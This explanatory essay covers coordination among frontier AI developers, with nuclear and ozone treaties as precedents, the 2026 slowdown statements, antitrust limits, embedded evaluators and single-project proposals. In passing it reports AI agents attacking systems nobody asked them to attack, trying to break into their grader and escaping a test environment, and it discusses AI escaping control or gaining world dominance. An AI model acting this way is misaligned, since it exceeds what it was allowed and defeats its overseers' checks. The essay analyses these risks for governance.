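The comparison with AI is closest in what an outsider can count. Satellites can photograph large data centres, as they can missile silos, but the images don't show what the chips are computing. A limit on data centres alone might encourage developers to get more capability out of each chip, much as the limit on launchers left both sides free to add warheads.

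In other ways, coordination is harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear states. A better AI model brings in customers and may help to build the next one, whereas an additional nuclear warhead earned no money and added little security once a country could survive an attack and retaliate. Governments also controlled every nuclear weapon, while private companies develop most advanced AI models and some publish the weights.

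### The Montreal Protocol and its many members

The Montreal Protocol shows that a large group can cooperate. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty in 1987. It now has 198 parties, including every UN member, and they have phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers.

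An ordinary agreement to cut CFCs would have had a familiar weakness. A country that stayed out would have enjoyed the same ozone layer as everyone else, and could have attracted the factories that members closed. The treaty dealt with this in three main ways:

- It took effect only when at least 11 countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so a few early members would not bear the cost alone.
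- Its members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, later to stop selling to them, and eventually to refuse some products that contained CFCs.
- Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for much of their transition.

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions were decisive. An outsider lost little trade when few countries had joined, but once most of the large markets were inside, it lost both suppliers and customers. Each new member therefore gave the remaining countries another reason to join. In terms of the game in the first section, mutual restraint became an equilibrium, and the requirement for a minimum number of ratifications helped countries reach it.

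This argument is hard to confirm because members rarely had to use the restrictions, which we would expect whether the threat worked or countries joined for other reasons. China and India had less to fear from a trade ban because they could make CFCs for their own large markets. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the richer countries had agreed to the fund, which suggests that money mattered more to them than the threat.

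The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argue that the treaty largely recorded what governments were willing to do anyway, since many countries had cut their CFC emissions by more than it required before its limits took effect. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country took part, the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In Olson's terms, one member's share of the benefit was large enough for it to act alone. That can explain why the negotiations started with a strong supporter, but it doesn't explain why nearly 200 parties eventually joined.

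The small number of producers also helped. The American company Du Pont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and only a few other companies produced them on a large scale. Governments could regulate these companies instead of millions of refrigerator owners. Du Pont and some of its competitors could also develop and sell substitutes, so a ban threatened them less than it would have if they had nothing else to offer. The Montreal Protocol therefore shows that an agreement can work with many parties, but it is consistent with the idea that having few suppliers helps.

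Monitoring remained important after almost everyone had joined. From 2012, atmospheric measurements showed that the concentration of CFC-11, a banned chemical, was falling more slowly than expected. Researchers traced much of the extra emissions to eastern China, the Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

An AI developer that breaks an agreement leaves no similar trace in the air. AI also has no equivalent of the substitute chemicals, which let people keep their refrigerators at a modest cost. Companies and governments that want the most capable AI would not accept a weaker model as readily as they accepted a different coolant. Customs officers also can't stop a copy of a model sent over the internet the way they can stop a shipment of CFCs.

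AI chips are more like CFCs than AI models are, because chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make. Denying chips to developers outside an agreement would resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Like those restrictions, it would have the least effect on a country that could make enough of its own.

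## What happened when the leading AI companies tried to slow down together?

In September 2026, leaders of four of the biggest AI companies said on the same day that AI development should slow down. By early December, two of the companies had let in outside evaluators and all four had signed a voluntary accord on safety audits, but they had not agreed on any limit on the speed of development. This is the closest any event has come to a real test of whether a handful of frontier developers can coordinate.

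### From a dropped pledge to a joint request

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures could not keep up, even if other developers continued. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The same reasoning leads both developers to race in the prisoner's dilemma.

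However, a company that has withdrawn one promise to stop will find it harder to persuade its rivals that it would keep another. The organisers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the dropped commitments, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that the world might need a way to gain time, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create "technical and governance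 tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The signatories requested the means to slow down later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their employers promised nothing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. A public list of names does this well because everyone on it can see who else has signed. But in Abraham and colleagues' model, rivals need common knowledge of how large the risk is, which the statement did not estimate.

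### One Saturday in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slowdown. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. One reason he changed his mind was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement).

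The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

Dario Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Washington time on Saturday 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the technology. Other AI leaders replied the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI had been absorbed by his company SpaceX, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right." Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed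 "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed "working through".

Four rivals with a history of feuds had endorsed the same idea in nine hours. That would have been much harder to imagine with forty developers. But none of the replies that Berkowitz quotes includes a speed, a date or a method of checking, and Meta and Moonshot, two of the developers counted in the first section, were not among the four.

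### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says the world need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
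2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, as far as they can verify them.

Each step addresses one of the obstacles from the earlier sections. Evaluators make cheating easier to detect, a common limit removes the advantage of racing while others hold back, and an agreement with China would reduce the number of developers outside the agreement who could overtake those in it. The plan is vaguest about the second step, though Amodei said pacing would mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, without halting training or technical progress.

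For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. But developers might respond to the limit by gaining speed in ways it doesn't cover, much as the two sides worked around the 1972 freeze on missile launchers.

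### How much time could the American lead buy?

Amodei accepts that there is a limit to how much democracies can slow down on their own. He writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects will pull ahead.

The most time the companies can gain is the same whether they pause or slow down. Suppose that at full speed the American developers would reach some dangerous level of capability in 12 months, and the Chinese developers three months later. The Americans could take up to 15 months without arriving second. They could stop for three months or work at four fifths of full speed throughout, and either way they would gain three months.

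Amodei writes in the same essay that "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The lags in the first section are much shorter, from about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro to six or seven months for hacking skill, so an American slowdown could provide only about that much extra time. The real lead may be longer, since companies keep some models private, and Amodei hopes that export controls on chips will preserve it. Still, gaining a full year would probably require China to slow down too.

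In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) makes a stronger version of this objection for the AI Futures Project. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an international deal is likely to be necessary. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

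Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and says that with the right choices the risks can become very small. The disagreement depends largely on how much time safety research needs. The few leading American companies might be able to provide six months, but they can't provide five years alone, whether there are three of them or four.

### Sincere concern or a bid for protection?

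David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded on the night of 12 September by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up.

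Daring a developer to slow down alone is a poor test of whether it sincerely wants everyone to slow down. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that prefers mutual restraint still races if it expects its rival to race, and so does one that only pretends to prefer it. A refusal therefore doesn't show which kind of developer it is. Slowing down alone is better evidence of sincerity, because a developer that is only pretending has no reason to do it. It would also do some good, since in Gan's model one lab's restraint achieves nearly a third of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

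The Trump administration was also suspicious. AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, and the administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever protects an established company from new competitors.

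Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies from competition depends on which developers it binds. If it applies only to the most capable models, smaller rivals can continue at full speed and close the gap. If it holds every developer to the same rate of progress, the leaders stay ahead. Requiring expensive audits and licences for all developers would protect the leaders even more. Anthropic can point out that it supported a California law, SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That is some evidence of which laws it prefers, but not of what four companies would do if they were allowed to coordinate.

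Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, and so doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down.

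The leader in a race may benefit from a slower pace and also be right that the race is dangerous. The leader's self-interest is a good reason for someone else to write the rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is needed.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Several companies may still slow down at once after watching each other, if each decides for itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy were not enough to start a case.

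An agreement need not be written or secret, however. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same demand to eight film distributors, with all eight names on the letter. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, because each knew the plan called for joint action and went along with it. An essay that invites named rivals to slow down together, followed by public acceptances, clearly resembles that letter.

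An agreement to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had stopped its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because it regarded that as a question for Congress. The Justice Department has also treated slower innovation as a harm. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. The carmakers had allegedly held back a safety technology rather than a dangerous one, but the principle that rivals may not agree to innovate more slowly is the same.

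Having few companies makes an agreement to slow down easier to reach and more useful for safety, but harder to defend in court. If four companies out of forty slowed down, their customers could switch to the other thirty-six, but they would have few alternatives if those four made most of the best models. Leaving enough strong competitors out of the pact would protect customers, but those competitors would keep the race going.

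### The consumers' lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September, six days after the essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. The consumers claim that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. They want a court order against the agreement and triple damages for themselves and other customers. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are false.

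The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and relies on this sequence:

- Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.
- Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation.
- The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

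According to the complaint, the companies' request for a waiver shows that they knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one shows intent. Under this argument, a company that asks whether a plan is legal creates evidence against itself.

The case also has an evident weakness, since endorsing an essay is not obviously the same as agreeing to its terms, especially when the essay sets no definite limit on the pace of development. The consumers would also have to show that an agreement made their subscriptions worth less. The companies could point to all the models they have released since, and this defence is stronger if they have slowed down little. Antitrust class actions often take years to reach a judgment, so the companies can't count on learning soon from this one what they are allowed to do.

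The threat of such lawsuits can prevent coordination even if the companies would eventually win. In the table in the first section, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each developer and mutual racing is worth 2. If the expected legal cost of an agreement to each developer is more than 1, they do better by racing, even if they trust each other completely. Antitrust law then has the opposite effect of a fine for cheating, because it penalizes developers who keep the agreement.

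### Does coordination need an exemption?

Altman and Amodei may disagree less than the lawsuit suggests. Altman said that OpenAI could start addressing AI safety before any exemption, and a company can improve its own safeguards or admit evaluators without consulting its rivals. Amodei's waiver was for conversations between companies. Of these steps, a joint limit on speed carries the greatest legal risk.

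Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis, holds that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. American law offers several possibilities short of a new exemption:

- **Joint lobbying.** Companies may together ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The consumers themselves accept that companies can ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).
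- **Separate decisions.** Tacit collusion, described earlier, is generally legal in the United States when no agreement lies behind it. Swapping private plans to make it work better would be risky.
- **Joint research and standards.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects registered joint research from triple damages, and requires courts to weigh its benefits. Companies could use it to develop safety tests together. It generally gives no such protection to rules about what members may research outside the project, so it fits a speed limit badly.
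- **Advance review.** The Justice Department can tell companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Its answer does not stop customers from suing.
- **An agreement sponsored by the government.** Under the Defense Production Act, officials can arrange voluntary agreements between companies for purposes of national defence, and participants gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies in the pandemic. Whether it could cover a slowdown in AI is unclear, and it would need an administration that wanted one.

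Most of these routes work better for shared tests and incident reports than for a cap on speed. The simplest way to impose a cap is to pass a law, because a company that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its rivals.

### Evaluators without penalties

The first of Amodei's three steps made the most progress. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access like its employees'. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

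Under these arrangements, how long a company can hide progress from its rivals depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish and how soon. A report that arrives three months late, or omits an unreleased model's capabilities, may still help the company improve its safeguards, but it would not reassure a competitor that has to decide this month whether to hold back.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. The prisoner's dilemma with fines supports this point, since detection deterred cheating only when the penalty was large enough. Evaluators raise the chance of detection, but they can't fine anyone. A company might lose customers or staff after a damaging report, and its rivals might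 respond by speeding up. Nobody has yet seen whether those consequences are large enough to deter cheating.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The group was larger than the one that had endorsed Amodei's essay, and it included Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The commitments were voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

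The Accord doesn't limit speed, and in Gan's model, labs that spend more on safety without such a limit still race with whatever compute remains. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks after four companies had called for a slower pace, the government had given them a common framework for a purpose other than slowing down.

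The Accord requires the companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will therefore have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due. This can work if the auditors spend January learning how each company operates, but the Accord will provide little information about any company's conduct until the standards exist.

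Amodei's third step also advanced a little. The White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings after an accident, but it does not affect how fast either country develops AI.

### Two weeks alone, or three months together

Companies continued to release models quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth new model in seven weeks by Artificial Analysis' count. This does not prove that any company broke a promise, because they had made none about releases and had probably begun work on some of these models before September. Fortune did report in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, but OpenAI was responding to an accident and did not need its rivals' consent.

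In a second essay published at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's conditions that states be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that compliance not protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees with both but considers Anthropic's safety practices far from adequate, and objects that a company that races to set a good example also makes others race. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

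Anthropic acted without waiting for the law. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports two measures. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it to make later models more capable. It also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with the delay. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and their price rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's price is weak evidence, but investors do not appear to have panicked over a short delay.

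Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass between the start of rapid self-improvement and the level of capability that worries him. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. Even this overstates the effect, because the previous model can continue the research during each wait. If the old model works half as fast as the new one, each wait delays the company's progress by only seven days, and all six together delay it by 42.

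Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Six such waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, or half that if the previous model works at half speed. This would be a serious slowdown, and longer than Kimi's current lag behind the closed models, so American companies could not keep it up for long without a larger lead or an agreement with China.

The company proposes a wait of 14 days if its rivals don't have to wait, and 60 to 90 days if they do. We would expect this gap from a developer in a prisoner's dilemma that wants mutual restraint, but also from one that offers a gesture that demands little of it while it waits for a law that may never pass. The gap therefore can't settle the argument about motives, though competition is a plausible reason for it in either case.

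### What the companies lacked

The four companies had several of the advantages that theory attributes to small groups. Their leaders knew each other and said publicly that they saw a common danger. Two of the companies gained evaluators who could eventually make cheating harder to hide. At least three had been talking for weeks, and talking helped groups of four a great deal in Fonseca and Normann's laboratory markets.

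But the players in those markets could agree on an exact price, whereas the AI companies had no agreed measure of speed. A limit could apply to compute, the time between models or the use of AI in research, and a company that kept to one of these limits could still speed up in ways it didn't cover. Without an agreed measure, evaluators have nothing definite to check, and no one can tell when a rival has cheated.

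The companies also had no penalty for breaking an agreement, no government support for a slowdown, and no legally safe way to make a deal. The law cannot fully explain why they didn't slow down more, since it allowed each company to do so on its own. Foreign competition cannot fully explain it either, because the American lead was long enough for a slowdown of at least a few weeks. Each company may also have been reluctant to fall behind the other three, or unsure how much delay the danger justified.

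Eleven weeks is too short a time to show that these companies will never agree, and we don't know how a larger group would have behaved. But having three companies instead of four would not have supplied anything that was missing. In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress for most of what was missing: a defined waiting period, auditors to check it and legal consequences for ignoring it. Such a law could bind forty American companies just as well as four, if the government could find them all.

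## Would one project, or a singleton, settle the matter?

If even two developers can race, one remedy is to leave only one. In Gan's model, a lone project runs as low a risk as several labs under a common rule. But people easily confuse one project with one power that dominates the world or one body that can set rules for everybody, and coordination needs only the last of these.

### What a singleton is

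*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a machine so intelligent that nobody could thwart its plans. It might not have a central office, since Bostrom would count all advanced cultures as one agency if they came to hold much the same values. A moral code could also spread by requiring its followers to favour one another. The more people followed it, the more others would lose by staying out, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost trading partners as its membership grew.

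All these forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples of such problems include arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, and a state or small group using a decisive technological lead against everyone else. A singleton has this ability by definition, so the concept describes a solution without showing how to reach it.

The main danger is a bad singleton. When a state ruins its economy today, other states can overtake it, accept its emigrants and give its reformers a model to copy. A bad singleton would have no rivals to do these things, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

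### One developer, one dominant power or one rule-maker

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Some people, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, at times favoured attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it could build its own. In 1946 the United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and denied the great powers a veto over penalties. Stalin refused because the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union, according to *Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Being the only country with the bomb did not enable the United States to set nuclear rules for the Soviet Union.

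Dominance isn't enough to settle the matter either. In 2006 the United States had by far the strongest armed forces in the world, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon.

A company that was the world's only AI developer would be even further from being a singleton, because a government could tax, regulate or seize it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in an online reading group, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), arguing that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to take over the world's assets. He noted that a team with a budget of $1 billion would still be smaller than the world's militaries after becoming 1,000 times as productive. The margin is narrower now, because a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a tenfold increase in productivity to match that team.

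Conversely, one rule-maker could govern many developers. Bostrom writes that a singleton could contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A world republic, for example, could license forty competing AI companies. A body that set rules only for AI would not be a singleton, because it would leave taxes, territory and most other matters to national governments.

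### How a lead could turn into dominance

A single project might become a singleton if it got far enough ahead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Whether a project gains one depends on how far ahead it is and how fast AI improves after reaching human level.

Suppose AI takes 12 months to go from human level to far beyond it. For the first nine months, people contribute most of the improvement. Then the AI contributes more than everyone else combined, and progress is much faster for the last three months. In Bostrom's example, the leader is six months ahead, so it finishes in month 12 and its nearest rival enters the fast phase in month 15. With a lead of three months, about Kimi's lag in early December 2026, the rival would enter the fast phase just as the leader finished. With a lead of one month, the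 rival would already be two months into that phase when the leader finished.

Leads of a few months are common. Bostrom finds that in six military and space races of the twentieth century, the second country trailed the first by between one month and five years. Critics reply that AI is unlikely to improve suddenly enough to make such a lead decisive, and that rivals would band together against a leader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues from historical cases that even gradual progress could give one project a decisive lead. If so, one developer could become dominant even if several stayed in the race.

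### Merging with a rival or helping it

Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, and two leading companies have discussed it. In November 2023, days after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined both offers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023). OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. A merger would be harder today, because competition authorities tend to oppose mergers between market leaders when there are few other strong firms.

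A company can also leave the race without merging. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If rivals believed this promise, they would have a reason to be careful, because a careful leader would gain an ally. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough to deserve help. The promise also applies only when the rival is ahead, and in a close race each company may believe it is ahead. If two rivals qualified at once, helping one would only strengthen it against the other.

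OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had tied its incentives to a good outcome. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, notes that the new document does not mention stepping aside. Joint work suits a close race better than stepping aside does, since nobody has to admit defeat, but Altman does not say what would start it.

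The charter is still on OpenAI's website, but it is unclear whether the old promise stands. In November 2026, Anthropic's best model was ahead of OpenAI's and OpenAI was still competing, though it may not have thought the promise's condition had been met.

### Should there be a single Western project?

A government could force a merger that companies would not choose. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if the United States merged all Western AGI projects or closed all but the leading one.

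A single project would largely end competition between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit is smaller than it looks, because the government could regulate separate companies instead. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals examine each other's models and want to seem more responsible. OpenAI may have been an example of this in autumn 2026, when it announced its embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did. Regulation looks less promising so far, since the White House Accord does not address the speed of development.

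Centralising American AI development could widen or narrow the US lead over China. Suppose American companies would reach AGI in 12 months and Chinese ones in 15, and that pooling chips makes the American effort 25% faster. The American project would then reach AGI in 9.6 months. If China does not react, the American lead grows from 3 months to 5.4, and the project could use the extra time for safety work. If China also centralises and becomes 25% faster, it reaches AGI in 12 months, and the American lead shrinks to 2.4 months.

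Bureaucracy might also cancel out any speed gained from pooling chips. A government that had created the project to beat China could find it politically hard to slow down when it mattered most. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) therefore makes the ability to turn away from rapid development one of its four priorities for a government-led project.

A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government security. If spies had a 20% chance of stealing a model from each of three companies, independently, they would have a 49% chance of stealing at least one. A single project would be safer if their chance of stealing its model were below 49%. But it would be a more tempting target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier and with more resources. Forethought cannot tell which effect would be larger.

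Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. With no Western competitor, few outsiders would have the skill to notice abuses or a reason to expose them. The project could keep its best models to itself, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs. Its leaders might also find it easier to give the AI a hidden loyalty to themselves, which could help them seize power. The government could write rules against all this, but it could also drop them later, whereas a company with competitors must keep selling to survive.

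Forethought thinks nobody should be confident either way, but its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because of the danger to democracy. That guess depends partly on the risk of a catastrophe in which AI escapes human control, which Forethought puts below 10%. It accepts that a high enough risk could change the balance. It also thinks that the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. An accountable monopoly could be better than badly regulated competition, and well-regulated competition could be better than a monopoly run by a few people close to the president.

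### Is every project another chance of disaster?

The best argument against Forethought's conclusion is that if one failure is enough to ruin everything, more projects mean more risk, even without a race. Suppose each project, however careful, has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control and causes a catastrophe. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n projects, or about 14% with three and 40% with ten.

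*AGI in a vulnerable world* describes how the first AGI could be safe but still not good enough at defence to protect people from an unsafe one that someone else built soon afterwards. An engineered pandemic, for example, may be easier to start than to stop.

The calculation assumes that one project's failure doesn't make another's more likely, which is untrue if their methods share a flaw. The table compares independent failures with two other cases in which each project still has a 5% risk. In the middle column, there is a 2.5% chance that a shared flaw affects every project, and the rest of each project's risk is independent.

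| Projects | All risk independent | About half shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |

Even when about half the risk is shared, ten projects are five times as dangerous as one.

A more important assumption is that safe AI systems cannot contain an unsafe one. If they always could, three independent projects would end in catastrophe only if all three failed, a 1 in 8,000 chance. Three projects are safer than one if the safe systems can contain the unsafe ones more than 65% of the time. With ten projects, the threshold is about 88%. More projects also mean more attempts to find a reliable safety method, and a company that found one could show the others that it works.

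A single project would not necessarily have the same 5% risk as each of three competing companies. It might be more careful without competitors, but a government project rushing to beat China could be less careful. The three companies together are about as dangerous as one project with a 14% risk.

The number of projects is also an imperfect count of the chances taken. One project that trains ten generations of AI may take ten chances, although it can stop after a near miss without having to persuade anyone else. A regulator could achieve something similar with several companies by requiring its approval before any of them trains a much more capable model, as Forethought suggests. The argument is therefore a strong reason to limit how many dangerous models people build, but a weaker reason to put every model in the same hands.

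### Sharing ownership instead of closing companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests a way to spread control that works with any number of companies. Ordinary corporations would develop AGI under government regulation, and investors worldwide could buy their shares. Even governments that compete with the United States could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one such corporation or several.

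A company can divide votes differently from profits. In one illustration, a company issues three classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the first class, while the other two might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Suppose a company issued 89 shares of the first class, 10 of the second and 1 of the third, all with equal rights to profit. Owners of the first class would receive 89% of the profit but have only 7% of the votes, while the owner of the single third-class share would have 84%. Selling shares to the whole world therefore spreads control only if the shares with the most votes are also spread widely, as Bostrom recommends.

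He also compares this plan with an American state project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and values close to 1 mean very few people own everything, he puts such a project at 0.96 even if all Americans shared it equally. The world's stock ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be only slightly more equal by this measure.

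Foreign investors would need some assurance that the American government would not seize the company. Bostrom's suggestions range from public pledges and treaties to placing data centres abroad. Governments could also hold digital keys. If 12 countries had keys and the data centres needed regular signals from at least five of them, it would take eight countries withholding their signals to shut the centres down.

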